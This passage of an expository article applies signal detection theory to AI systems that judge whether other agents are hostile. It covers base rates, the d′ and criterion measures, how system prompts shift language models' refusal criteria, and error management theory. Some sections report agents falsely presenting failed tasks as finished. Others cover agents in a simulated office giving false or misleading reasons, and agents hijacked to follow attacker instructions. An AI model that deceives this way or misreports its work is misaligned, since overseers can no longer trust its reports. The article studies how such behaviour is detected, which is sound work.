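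The 17 per cent figure may also be too low. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing from the sample.

### People who watch for rare threats

A person usually has to act on the alarms, and people who get many false ones stop taking them seriously, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. Axelsson found no experiments on it in computer security, but research on power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested to him that most operators would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false. An attacker can exploit this by setting off false alarms.

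Users of the AI agent Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its requests to run risky commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In an experiment that replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6 per cent of 1,053 paid testers refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was arguing for an automatic detector that blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Still, one would expect such a decline in people who have approved dozens of harmless requests in a row.

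People get worse at finding something they rarely see, and raising fewer alarms to counter the cry-wolf effect doesn't fix this. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed it 7 per cent of the time when it appeared in half the images, and 30 per cent of the time when it appeared in 1 per cent of them (*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reviews this and later work). *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

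Part of this low-prevalence effect is a change of criterion. When targets are rare, searchers say "nothing there" faster and have fewer hits and fewer false alarms, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Raising the criterion would be right if both errors were equally bad, but an airport that considers a missed bomb far worse than a needless bag search doesn't want its screeners to do so. Searchers also look at fewer objects before giving up, and the airport can't fix that by changing how it weighs the two errors.

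Researchers disagree about how hard the effect is to reduce. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that it is easy to reduce if searchers can correct their answers. That would mean many misses are response errors made in haste. But in an experiment that Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues cite, forcing people to wait before they answered did not eliminate the effect. Having two people search gave mixed results across studies.

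Showing searchers more targets does seem to help. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues had 102 students look for a T among shapes like an L, with a T in 10 per cent of the displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback, at least half of which contained a T, made the students better at finding the T in the ordinary displays, without a detectable rise in false alarms. An earlier experiment with a similar method did raise false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. In a further experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each kind had appeared in the extra displays. Planted attackers may therefore do little to help people spot a new kind of attack.

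A designer who only makes alarms rarer may therefore trade one problem for the other. Filtering out harmless cases before a person sees them should help with both, because it raises the share of real threats among the remaining cases.

### How language models use a stated base rate

The instructions for a language model that judges other agents can include the base rate, but the model may not give that figure the right weight. The best available measurement comes from a different task, in which models judged whether a person or an AI had written German texts. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that had gone through post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant.

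Each model judged the same texts after being told that 20 per cent of them were by an AI, and again after being told 80 per cent. The odds of AI authorship are 1 to 4 in the first case and 4 to 1 in the second, so an ideal judge would multiply its odds for every text by 16. The base models multiplied theirs by only 1.2 to 4 on average. Five of the six post-trained models overreacted, with factors from about 40 to more than 50,000. The sixth, OLMo 3 Think, underreacted about as much as its base model.

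The size of the overreaction depended on wording. For one model, it shrank from over 40,000 to about 270 when the sentence named the human share first. Post-trained models also gave more extreme odds in general, so the result doesn't always mean they gave the base rate more weight relative to the text. All six models were small (4 to 12 billion parameters), and many of their authorship judgments were close to chance.

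A model that underreacted to being told that attackers are rare would remain too suspicious, and one that overreacted would dismiss good evidence of an attack. A developer can instead measure how the model's scores differ between known attackers and harmless agents, then apply the base rate with Bayes' rule in ordinary code, so that the model doesn't have to make this adjustment.

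## Measuring how well a judge detects hostility and how readily it reports it

A judge may let attackers through because its sensitivity (d′) is low or because its criterion (c) is too high. Improving sensitivity takes better evidence or more training, but a criterion that is too high only needs to be lowered. A tester can tell which problem the judge has by estimating d′ and c from cases already known to be hostile or harmless.

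### From test cases to d′ and c

The test set must contain both hostile and harmless cases, because a judge who calls everybody hostile gets a perfect score on a test that contains only attackers. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, says that researchers still test only one kind of case surprisingly often.

Hostile and non-hostile cases should also be as alike as possible in every other way. If every attacker in the test is rude, a judge can do well just by noticing rudeness. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, wrote four versions of each of 70 everyday events, changing only the sentence that gives the person's motive. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, checked their test questions by training a simple classifier on the wording alone. It did no better than chance, so the wording did not reveal the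 answers.

The tester then counts how many hostile cases the judge calls hostile (hits) and how many harmless cases it calls hostile (false alarms), and turns the counts into rates:

H = (hits + 0.5) / (hostile cases + 1)

F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (harmless cases + 1)

Without the added 0.5 and 1, a judge that catches every attacker would have a hit rate of exactly 1, and the next step would give infinity. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, note that advocates of this correction apply it to all results, not just the extreme ones.

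The next step uses a function called z, which converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. (Excel calls it NORM.S.INV.) Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

For example, a judge with a hit rate of 84 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 16 per cent scores 84 per cent of hostile cases and 16 per cent of harmless cases above the cut-off. The cut-off is therefore one standard deviation below the centre of the hostile curve and one standard deviation above the centre of the harmless curve. The centres are two standard deviations apart, with the cut-off midway between them, so d′ is 2 and c is 0.

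Some writers omit the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses the meaning of positive and negative values. Wixted omits it in his tables but not in his main example.

Small tests give unreliable results. A judge who makes no mistakes on 10 hostile and 10 harmless cases gets a d′ of 3.4 from these formulas, while one who makes no mistakes on 100 of each gets 5.2, only because the test is longer. Wixted advises fixing the test if many judges score 0 or 100 per cent, because it is probably too easy or too short.

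### Two judges with the same accuracy

Suppose two judges each assess 100 hostile and 100 harmless agents. Judge A calls 90 of the hostile agents and 40 of the harmless ones hostile. Judge B calls 60 of the hostile agents and 10 of the harmless ones hostile. Each judge is right 150 times out of 200. The table also shows how they would do at the company from the earlier sections, where 2 per cent of newcomers are attackers, a miss costs 100 units and a false alarm costs 1.

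| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the test | 75% | 75% |
| d′ | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| c | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Accuracy at the company | 60% | 89% |
| Cost per encounter at the company | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The judges are equally good at telling hostile agents from harmless ones, but Judge A's cut-off is one standard deviation lower. At the company, Judge A makes far more mistakes than Judge B, but they cost a third less in total because most are false alarms, which cost only 1 unit each. Its cut-off is almost exactly the best one for those costs. If a false alarm cost 10 units, Judge A would cost 4.1 per encounter and Judge B 1.8. Admitting everyone would cost 2.0, so only Judge B would be worth using.

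Accuracy on the test does not separate how well a judge detects hostility from how readily it reports it. Equally sensitive judges can also differ in accuracy. In an example from Wixted, two people try to recognise faces they have seen before. One is right about 84 per cent of the old faces and 84 per cent of the new ones. The other is right about 98 per cent of the old faces but only 50 per cent of the new ones, an average of 74 per cent. Both have a sensitivity (d′) of 2.

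Real models show the same pattern as Judges A and B. Dong and colleagues tested whether two small open models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, could tell when a request needs a software tool. The models' accuracies, averaged over requests that need the tool and requests that don't, were 65 and 64 per cent. But gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini used it on most requests, including many where it should not have. A developer who saw only the accuracies might apply the same fix to both models, although gemma-2-9b needs to use the tool more often and Phi-3.5-mini less often.

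### Instructions mostly move the criterion

The easiest way to change how a language model judges strangers is to change its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives it before any user's request. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested the effect of system prompts in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests and counted a refusal as equivalent to a "hostile" verdict. Refusal is only a stand-in for judging hostility, since people can make unsafe requests without meaning harm.

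The 72 system prompts belonged to eight families, each with its own priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each family had vague versions, explicit versions, and explicit versions with instructions for doubtful cases. The table shows how much of the variation in the results each factor explained, after setting aside what the other factors explained.

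| | Variation in c | Variation in d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 94% | 91% |
| Family of system prompt | 29% | 8% |
| Clarity of system prompt | 19% | 1% (not significant) |

The average c was 0.30 when prompts told models to refuse unsafe requests and 0.55 when prompts told them to answer directly. All 13 models had a lower c with the refusal prompts. With those prompts, a judge with a d′ of 2.35, roughly the average in the study, would refuse 81 per cent of unsafe requests and 7 per cent of safe ones, compared with 73 and 4 per cent with the prompts to answer directly. Clearer prompts also made models more willing to refuse, but not reliably better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones.

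Telling models to answer only when the evidence supports it did not help. Average d′ was 2.25 with those prompts and 2.46 with prompts to answer directly. The scoring may partly explain this, because it counts a clarifying question as a failure to refuse, even when the request is harmful.

Stanislaw and Todorov cite research in which the definition of reasonable doubt given to jurors changed how willing they were to convict but not how well they told the guilty from the innocent.

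There is little evidence on the most capable models. The ten open models each answered 850 requests, but because of the cost, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered only 28 to 30. Only 8 of the 28 requests that all 13 models answered were unsafe. On a test that small, the margin of error on Judge A's d′ would have been about 1.3 in either direction, compared with 0.4 on the full test. The three models' d′ values, which range from 2.9 to 4.1, therefore do not show which of them is best. The comparison between prompts is more reliable because it compares each model with itself. On the 28 shared requests, the family of prompt still explained 22 per cent of the variation in c and only 6 per cent in d′.

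A small language model classified all the responses, and it agreed with a human rater on only 69 per cent of a sample of 105. Most disagreements were over responses that the human thought offered a safe alternative. Gupta and Tanwisuth point out that their method measures refusal, and that a model may recognise a harmful request and still comply.

### Caution and a preference for the word "No"

A model that repeatedly answers "No" to "Is this agent hostile?" may require strong evidence, or it may simply tend to say "No". Dong and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by asking 44 open models whether using a tool would be wise in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. A fixed rule scores each case from −3 to +3 by how much the tool would help, and the right answer is "Yes" whenever the score is above zero. A model's criterion is the score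 at which it would say "Yes" half the time, so a positive criterion means it says "Yes" too rarely.

Of the 21 models whose criterion could be estimated well, 18 had a positive one. Sixteen models were also asked a reversed question, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" now meant "use it". Caution about acting should keep the criterion positive under both wordings, while a preference for answering "No" should raise it under the usual wording and lower it under the reversed one. If a model has a criterion of +3 on the usual wording and −2 on the reversed one, the average, +0.5, measures its caution, and half the difference, 2.5, measures its preference for "No". In four of the 16 models, the preference for "No" explained nearly all the apparent caution, while the other twelve were still cautious after accounting for it.

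The wording of a question can affect a judge's answer, so a tester can ask both "Is this agent hostile?" and "Is this agent harmless?" The order of the possible answers matters too. When Laubrock asked one base model whether a person or an AI had written some chat messages, it answered "AI" for 89 per cent of them with the options in one order and for none when the order was reversed.

Larger models in the same family were generally more sensitive, but size did not determine the criterion. Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10. In some families the criterion was closer to zero in larger models, partly because the measure shrinks when sensitivity rises.

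Dong and colleagues also moved the criterion directly by adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations while it ran, a technique called steering. All five models they first tried it on became more likely to use tools. The more cautious of the two Mistral releases used a tool in 55 per cent of examples, up from 37 per cent, and its c fell from 0.39 to −0.13. This experiment alone can't show that sensitivity stayed the same, because they considered only steering strengths that kept d′ within 25 per cent of its original value.

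A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained four models to imitate their own steered versions. The criterion shifted in all four, and sensitivity did not change significantly in any, although for two of them the data could not rule out a modest change. The shift also carried over to six other tests. Accuracy rose where a model had been too reluctant to act and mostly fell where it had been too ready to act, so a developer needs to know a model's criterion before deciding which way to shift it.

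The models responded to whether the evidence favoured using the tool, but hardly to how strongly it did. None answered "Yes" reliably more often at a score of +3 than at +1. If models judge hostility in the same way, their yes-or-no answers could not support both a 1 per cent threshold for a mild response and a 33 per cent threshold for a harsh one.

### Whether language models are suspicious by default

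Wu and Shi found that a model trained to be careful about harm named hostile motives less often than people did in a story about whistleblowing. Stephan, an insurance employee, learns that colleagues have given customers misleading advice, and either keeps quiet or reports them to the company, the regulator or a newspaper. In an earlier study, 201 people wrote down why they thought he acted as he did. Depending on the version of the story, between 8.5 and 16.3 per cent of their answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues. When Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to", it named such a motive in 0 to 1 per cent of its answers.

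The model could identify malice when the prompt included a motive. After Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, 55 to 93 per cent of the model's answers mentioned a wish to harm. When they instead added an irrelevant sentence about moving an armchair, the figure stayed between 0 and 7 per cent.

The model might have represented malice internally but been trained not to report it. To check, Wu and Shi trained simple classifiers to read motives from the model's internal activations, then compared these readings with its ratings in a similar story about a doctor who reports a colleague's fraudulent billing. The readings and ratings did not differ significantly for the wish to harm, so there was no sign that training had suppressed its reports of malice. For duty and concern for others, the ratings were higher than the readings. The classifiers detect only one kind of internal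 signal, and Wu and Shi applied them to only one fairly small model. But nine other models, including four recent Claude models, also rated the doctor who reported the fraud as less malicious than people did.

These results do not show that the models were wrong. The whistleblower is fictional and has no true motive, so the people may have been too suspicious. It is also unclear whether the model overreacted to the grudge, because nobody showed that version to people. The judgments were also about a wish to harm a colleague, not hostility towards the judge.

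The other two studies don't suggest a general readiness to see hostility either. In Gupta and Tanwisuth, the average c was above zero for every prompt family, so models were biased against refusing. Most of the models in Dong and colleagues were biased against acting, which in a security system lets attackers in.

Assuming that models are trusting would be just as risky. Dong and colleagues found that a model's criterion on the tool questions barely predicted its criterion on three of four other tests of when to act. A model that views whistleblowers favorably may still refuse harmless requests. The only way to find out how readily a model will call other agents hostile is to test it on that judgment, with the wording and responses it will use in practice.

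### How the measurements can mislead

Values of c are comparable only between judges who took the same test, or between results from one judge on the same cases, because changing the test cases moves the midpoint between the two curves, where c is zero. If the company's software agent cuts off everyone who scores above 0.75, its c is 0 and its false-alarm rate is 23 per cent with ordinary newcomers. If the harmless newcomers in the test all look a little suspicious, with an average score of 0.75 instead of 0, the false-alarm rate rises to 50 per cent, d′ falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and c falls to −0.38. The agent then seems worse at detecting hostility and more ready to report it, although only the test cases have changed.

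The formulas assume that the hostile and harmless curves have the same width (equal variances). If they don't, d′ changes with the criterion. Suppose the hostile curve is 50% wider than the harmless one, with the centres still 1.5 apart. A judge then gets a d′ of 1.17 with its cut-off at 0.5, and 1.83 with its cut-off at 2.5. A tester who asked this judge to be less suspicious would wrongly conclude that it had become better at spotting attackers. This might explain a little of the difference between prompts in Gupta and Tanwisuth, where the prompts to answer directly produced the highest criterion and also a relatively high d′.

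One yes-or-no answer per case cannot show whether the curves are equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov recommend asking for a graded rating instead, for example from "certainly harmless" to "certainly hostile". Each step on the scale then acts as a cut-off with its own hit and false-alarm rates. If the points (z(F), z(H)) lie on a line with a slope of 1, the curves are equally wide. In the example above, the slope would be 0.67.

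Testers can also use ratings to calculate how often a hostile case ranks above a harmless one, a measure that does not depend on any cut-off or on the shape of the curves. With language models, they can use the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers instead of asking for a rating. They can also show the judge one hostile and one harmless case together and ask which is hostile. Wixted says that accuracy is a fine measure of sensitivity in this test, because the judge needs no criterion.

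Hit and false-alarm rates are only accurate if the cases were correctly labelled as hostile or harmless. A judge that catches 90 per cent of hostile agents and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones has a d′ of 2.6 and a c of 0. If a tenth of the cases labelled harmless are really undetected attackers, the judge will flag 90 per cent of those too, and its measured false-alarm rate will be 18 per cent. Its d′ then drops to 2.2 and its c to −0.18, so it appears worse at detecting hostility and too ready to report it, because correct detections were counted as false alarms.

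A tester can make the label certain by writing the intention into the case or by instructing an agent to attack, but real attackers may behave differently. Labelling cases by outcome can produce errors, because an accident can look like an attack, and an attacker who gave up can look like an ordinary visitor.

**Sensitivity below chance.** Sometimes d′ is clearly negative. In a small test this may be bad luck, and Stanislaw and Todorov mention that a judge may also have confused the two answers. But Qwen3 8B, one of the models Laubrock tested, had a d′ of −1.30 when judging whether an AI had written newspaper passages. This d′ was based on how strongly the model leaned towards each answer, and it leaned more towards "AI" for the human texts than for the AI ones. Moving the cut-off cannot produce this result, because it does not change the order of the cases. Lowering the cut-off on such a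 judge would mainly add false alarms.

The cause seems to be that models read some clues backwards. In a set of short chat messages, several models treated long words and a high share of nouns as signs of AI, although the AI messages differed from the human ones in other ways. Simple classifiers could separate the two groups using the models' internal activations, so the models did contain the relevant information. Giving the models 16 labelled examples often helped. But clues that work in one setting can fail in another. When Laubrock trained a model on correctly labelled news articles, it got better at judging newspaper and textbook passages but then ranked the chat messages the wrong way round. A judge trained to associate hostility with rudeness might similarly fail on polite attackers.

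### When the judged party is an AI agent

Below-chance results also occur when language models judge other AI agents. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports tests of whether language models could distinguish honest failures from runs in which an agent failed at a task but presented it as finished. Across 25 combinations of judge and instructions, the judges ranked a pair correctly only 18 to 30 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Assuming normal curves of equal width, that is a d′ between about −1.3 and −0.7. The judges treated long, complicated sequences of actions as a sign that the agent had done the work, even if the actions had changed nothing. An explicit checklist did not solve the problem.

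An agent may report false success by mistake, so false success is not the same as hostility. The hijacked agents in the study by Abbasi and colleagues are closer to hostile because they carry out an attacker's instructions.

Matched cases are possible with AI agents too. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unauthorised AI agents on company computers, pairs an agent with a "behavioural twin", an ordinary program that runs the same script and makes the same pattern of connections. The two differ only in the remote service they contact. A detector that uses only behaviour must flag both or neither, wherever its cut-off is set. A hostile agent that behaved exactly like a harmless one would pose the same problem, and the judge would need other evidence, such as who operates the agent.

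Labelling an AI agent's intentions is at least as hard as labelling a person's. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) avoids this problem by defining deception without reference to intent. In its simulated office, AI agents assign work on behalf of four employees. Private messages reveal that two of the employees refuse to work with a colleague who has harassed them, and other agents keep asking why. Because the experimenters wrote the messages, they can check each excuse against what the agent had read. Among the agents built on open models, 135 tried to avoid the colleague, and 107 of those gave false or misleading reasons.

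These agents could serve as test cases for detecting deception, but not as examples of hostility. They misled others to protect the people they worked for, and nobody had told them to deceive.

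## Building caution into the belief or into the action

A judge with a low criterion (c) is quick to call others hostile. It may overestimate how likely hostility is, or it may estimate correctly and act on small risks. These two designs can produce the same decisions, so the value of c doesn't show which one the judge has.

The company's software agent calculates a calibrated probability that each newcomer is hostile and cuts off any newcomer above 1 per cent. An agent with inflated beliefs could instead multiply the odds of hostility by 100, then cut off any newcomer that seemed more likely than not to be hostile.

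| Newcomer's score | Calibrated probability of hostility | Inflated probability of hostility | Decision under either design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 40% | Admit |
| 1.5 | 6% | 86% | Cut off |
| 3 | 37% | 98% | Cut off |

Both agents switch from admitting to cutting off at a score of 0.27, so they make the same mistakes and the company loses the same 0.60 units per encounter with either one. *Priors and Desires*, an economic model of beliefs that depend on what people stand to gain or lose, gives a general form of the inflated design. The natural logarithm of the believed odds equals that of the undistorted odds plus a constant times the difference in payoffs between the two events. Multiplying the odds by 100 adds 4.6 to their logarithm.

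### Error management theory

In *Error Management Theory*, Haselton and Buss (2000) proposed that natural selection builds caution into human judgment. If one error was consistently more harmful than the other while a mental mechanism was evolving, selection should have biased the mechanism towards the less harmful error, even if that meant more errors in total.

The theory applies only when the evidence is uncertain and one type of error consistently reduced reproduction more than the other over evolutionary time. Because the bias evolved under past conditions, it may be harmful today. It should also vary with the person being judged, because the consequences of each error depend on who that person is.

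Haselton and Nettle collected evidence that people exaggerate threats. Neuhoff played sounds from moving loudspeakers, and listeners judged sounds getting louder to be closer than equally distant sounds getting quieter. In other experiments, people who saw pictures and received electric shocks overestimated how closely the shocks went with pictures of snakes and spiders, but not with pictures of flowers, mushrooms or even damaged electrical outlets.

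Kramer's study comes closest to testing how people judge hostility. Business students played a coordination game for money and were asked whether they thought the other players were trying to sabotage them. Students who believed that the game revealed their managerial skill, and that a camera was recording them, suspected more sabotage than students who did not feel scrutinised. Being filmed is not direct evidence of the other players' intentions, although the students may have reasoned that rivals on camera had more to gain from sabotage.

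These experiments asked people what they perceived or believed, so they are better evidence of distorted belief than a startled jump would be. They don't show that the distortion is inherited. Fox (2024), in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt*, accepts that people may inherit biases in perception, such as the one about approaching sounds, but argues that they learn their biases about things they cannot perceive, such as whether a man is honest. His evidence includes women's doubts about men's willingness to commit, which studies did not find in postmenopausal women or in women especially keen on a committed relationship. But an inherited mechanism that responds to a person's circumstances could produce the same pattern.

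### The dispute over sexual interest

The theory's best-known finding is that men overestimate women's sexual interest. The dispute about this finding also matters for judging hostility, because nobody can observe sexual interest or hostile intent to check who is right.

Haselton and Buss asked 121 men and 168 women how likely it was that behaviour such as smiling repeatedly at someone at a party showed sexual interest. Men's ratings of women averaged 0.12 on a scale from −3 to +3. Women's ratings averaged −0.34 for other women and −1.69 for themselves. Haselton and Buss reasoned that women might understate their own interest and overstate other women's, so the truth should lie between those two figures. The men's average was higher than both. Men gave their own sisters much lower ratings, as the theory predicts.

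Most of the gap, though, was between women's ratings of themselves and of other women. The men's ratings exceeded women's self-ratings by 1.81 points, and women rated other women 1.35 points higher than they rated themselves.

Perilloux and Kurzban (2015), in *Do Men Overperceive Women's Sexual Interest?*, tested whether women's self-ratings were too low. According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, 271 men first rated how much interest a woman would be showing by each of 15 kinds of behaviour on a date, and 213 women rated how much interest they would mean to show by each. The men gave higher ratings, as in earlier research. New participants then guessed how the women in the first study had answered. Men's ratings stayed about the same, even with an incentive to be truthful, but women's ratings rose towards the men's. In a third study, men and women thought that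 women meant more by the behaviour than women would say they did.

Perilloux and Kurzban concluded that men may estimate women's interest accurately and manage the unequal costs through their actions. Their results weaken the original finding but don't overturn it, because men and women could share the same mistaken view of what women want.

Other studies have produced mixed results. *Evidence of systematic bias in sexual over- and underperception* (2014), a replication with 308 Norwegian students, supported the theory's main predictions. *New psychology research suggests sexual perception is more nuanced than previously thought* (Dolan, 2021) reports a study that found no evidence of male overestimation. *Sex Differences in Misperceptions of Sexual Interest* compared the interest that 1,226 speed-daters reported with the interest their partners perceived. Men overestimated women's interest,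 but the difference between the sexes could be explained by attitudes to casual sex and by men projecting their own interest onto women. If so, the men had biased beliefs, but the bias need not have evolved to manage the costs of errors.

### When an inflated belief could be worth having

McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, objected that unequal costs justify biased actions, and that acting this way doesn't require biased beliefs. They imagine the actor George Clooney deciding whether to approach women. Suppose he knows that 2 per cent of women would welcome him, and that a missed opportunity is bad enough to make a 1 per cent chance worth taking. He should approach every woman he meets, even though 98 per cent will turn him down. His beliefs are accurate, though an onlooker might think him deluded.

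Haselton and Nettle defined adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". Under that definition, the software agent "believes" a newcomer is hostile when the chance of hostility is 6 per cent. McKay and Efferson argued that this blurs the theory's main claim. If the theory is only about actions, it adds little to the ordinary rule of minimising expected cost.

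They also showed that actions reveal little about beliefs. A judge may cut off many strangers because it overestimates the probability of hostility, because it overestimates the damage an attack would do, because it is too ready to assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm, or for any combination of these reasons.

A biased belief is justified only if the agent cannot form or use an accurate one. Someone who hears an object approaching, for example, does best to estimate its arrival time accurately and get ready early. But if the listener's estimates are bound to be wrong, estimates that are consistently too early are better than ones that are too late.

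In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) also distinguished biased beliefs from biased outcomes. They argued that a biased outcome is worse than the agent could have achieved, whereas a biased belief can be part of an optimal design. They suggested that developing a theory of such beliefs would require studying the mechanisms that produce behaviour and the limits these mechanisms impose.

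Johnson and colleagues suggested several reasons why caution might be built into belief rather than only into action. Brains cannot keep accurate records of every probability and cost, and working out the best decision takes effort. A biased belief might need less energy or allow a faster response. It may also have been easier to evolve, either because it built on existing brain machinery or because a better design would have required changes that were harmful at first.

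These limits are plausible, but they don't show that any particular bias evolved this way. Johnson and colleagues also point out that people are poor at Bayesian reasoning, which supports the idea of a constraint but doesn't show that people's errors lean towards caution.

For ordinary software, the argument from constraints is weak, because comparing a probability with a 1 per cent threshold takes almost no computation. It may be stronger for systems trained with penalties for being harmed, where nobody specifies which part encodes the belief and which sets the threshold.

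An experiment can distinguish the designs if accurate and biased beliefs would lead to different choices. For *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) ran sessions with 670 participants, in which people guessed whether a hidden state was red or blue. The probability of red was one third, and each guesser saw a private clue that was right 60 per cent of the time. In some sessions, a wrong guess cost 6 Swiss francs in either state. In others, it cost 12 francs if the state was red.

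The researchers also tried to trigger a suspected evolved bias towards seeing hidden agents behind events. In some sessions, the instructions for the red state read "We will punish you" instead of "Your income falls". Unequal costs led people to make the cheaper error more often, but the wording had no detectable effect on their choices. A few words on a screen may have been too weak to trigger the bias.

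### What an inflated belief damages

An inflated belief does no harm if the agent uses it only for one decision whose threshold allows for the inflation, but it causes problems when the agent uses it for anything else. The harsher response from the earlier example, disabling a newcomer's systems, has a threshold of 33 per cent. The company would disable the systems of about 2 harmless newcomers in every 1,000 if its probabilities were calibrated, and about 560 if the odds were inflated a hundredfold.

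Inflated probabilities also distort planning. They average about 43 per cent across all newcomers, so a manager using them to decide how many security staff to hire would expect about 430 attackers per 1,000 newcomers instead of 20. Johnson and colleagues mention a similar risk in people, whose suspicion of outsiders evolved in small societies and may now undermine cooperation in large ones.

The effect on later learning depends on where the inflation enters. If the agent multiplies the odds by 100 once, enough good evidence can outweigh the error. If it misreads each new piece of evidence, more evidence may never correct it. Efferson and colleagues worked out when this happens. Suppose an agent thinks it reads each sign correctly with probability q, but when the other party is harmless it actually does so with a lower probability, q − α. On average, its belief that a harmless party is hostile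 will rise whenever that belief is below

α / (2q − 1)

Suppose q is 0.6. If the agent actually reads harmless signs correctly half the time, α is 0.1 and the limit is 0.5, so its belief tends to move towards 50 per cent. If it reads them correctly only 40 per cent of the time, the limit is 1, and the agent tends to grow more suspicious of a harmless party the longer it watches.

An agent's actions can also hide the evidence that would correct its beliefs. In *Naive Calibration* (Antler and Bachi, 2024), a decision-maker learns from past cases, but its actions affect which cases enter the record, and this feedback makes its behaviour look more pessimistic. The company has this problem whether it builds caution into the belief or into the action, because it may never find out whether a newcomer it cut off was harmless. Even a calibrated belief therefore needs checking, for example by admitting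 a few borderline newcomers at random and watching them closely.

Other agents may also rely on the belief. In the model of Efferson and colleagues, people choose one after another and learn from earlier choices. They know what each error costs, so they can recognise that a cautious choice may reflect high stakes, but they cannot allow for the misreading because they don't know about it. If the company tells a partner that a newcomer has an 86 per cent chance of being hostile, the partner cannot tell that the evidence supports only 6 per cent. If the partner's software multiplies the odds by 100 again, the estimate will rise to 99.8 per cent.

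### Counting the same cost twice

Inflated beliefs can also lead a company to count the cost of an attack twice. Suppose one developer, worried about attacks, makes the software agent multiply the odds of hostility by ten. A colleague who doesn't know this works out the correct threshold of 1 per cent and applies it to the inflated probability.

This has exactly the same effect as overestimating the cost of a miss tenfold. The share of harmless newcomers cut off rises from 39 to 90 per cent, and the cost per encounter rises from 0.60 to 0.88, which is not much better than cutting off everyone. Per 1,000 newcomers, the agent catches about two more attackers, which saves about 210 units, but cuts off about 490 more harmless newcomers, which costs 1 unit each.

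The better fix is to remove the inflation. If other parts of the system depend on the inflated probability, the company can instead raise the threshold to 9.1 per cent, which restores the original cut-off. Lowering the threshold is correct only if the company has not already adjusted the probability for the cost of a miss.

### Reweighting the training data

Machine-learning developers face the same choice when they train a classifier to detect hostility. They can train it on ordinary data and lower the threshold for classifying an agent as hostile, or they can give hostile examples more weight during training. Charles Elkan explained how the two methods relate in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001).

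Suppose a developer gives each hostile example a weight of 100 and each harmless one a weight of 1. Among newcomers that score 1.5, about 6 in 100 are hostile. In training, those 6 count as 600 and the other 94 count as 94, so the classifier learns a probability of 600/694, or about 86 per cent. The weight has multiplied the odds by 100, as in the inflated design. With a threshold of one half, the classifier makes the right decisions, but its probabilities of hostility are too high.

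Elkan recommended training on the data as they are and using the resulting probabilities to calculate the best decision. He argued that changing the balance of examples has little effect on the classifiers that some standard learning methods produce. Keeping costs out of the training also lets the developer adjust to new costs without retraining. If the cost of a miss falls from 100 to 10 times that of a false alarm, the developer only has to raise the threshold from 1 to 9 per cent.

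There can still be good reasons to reweight. Hostile examples may be so rare that a classifier barely learns from them, or the classifier may give only a yes-or-no answer. If it gives a probability s after training with a weight of w on hostile examples, dividing the odds by w recovers the original probability:

p = s / (s + w(1 − s))

For a weight of 100, this turns 86 per cent back into 6 per cent.

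Training on equal numbers of hostile and harmless examples has the same effect as giving the hostile examples extra weight. If only 2 per cent of newcomers are hostile, a classifier trained this way overstates the odds of hostility by a factor of 49. If the company applied its 1 per cent threshold to the uncorrected output, it would cut off 99 per cent of harmless newcomers.

The correction is exact only if the classifier has learned the weighted probabilities accurately, which real classifiers rarely do. The developer should therefore check it on fresh cases that contain the normal share of attackers. The average predicted probability should be close to the base rate, and about 6 in 100 of the cases rated at 6 per cent should be hostile. If the predictions are inaccurate, the developer can fit a further correction to some of the fresh cases and test it on the rest. With a base rate of 2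 per cent, 1,000 cases contain only about 20 attackers, so a reliable check may need many thousands of cases.

A tester can describe the same newcomer to a language model twice, changing only how much harm an attack would do. The model's decision may change, but its estimate of how likely the newcomer is to be hostile should not. If the estimate rises with the harm, the model is building caution into the belief, and a low threshold for acting would count the harm twice.

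## Waiting for more evidence or responding at once

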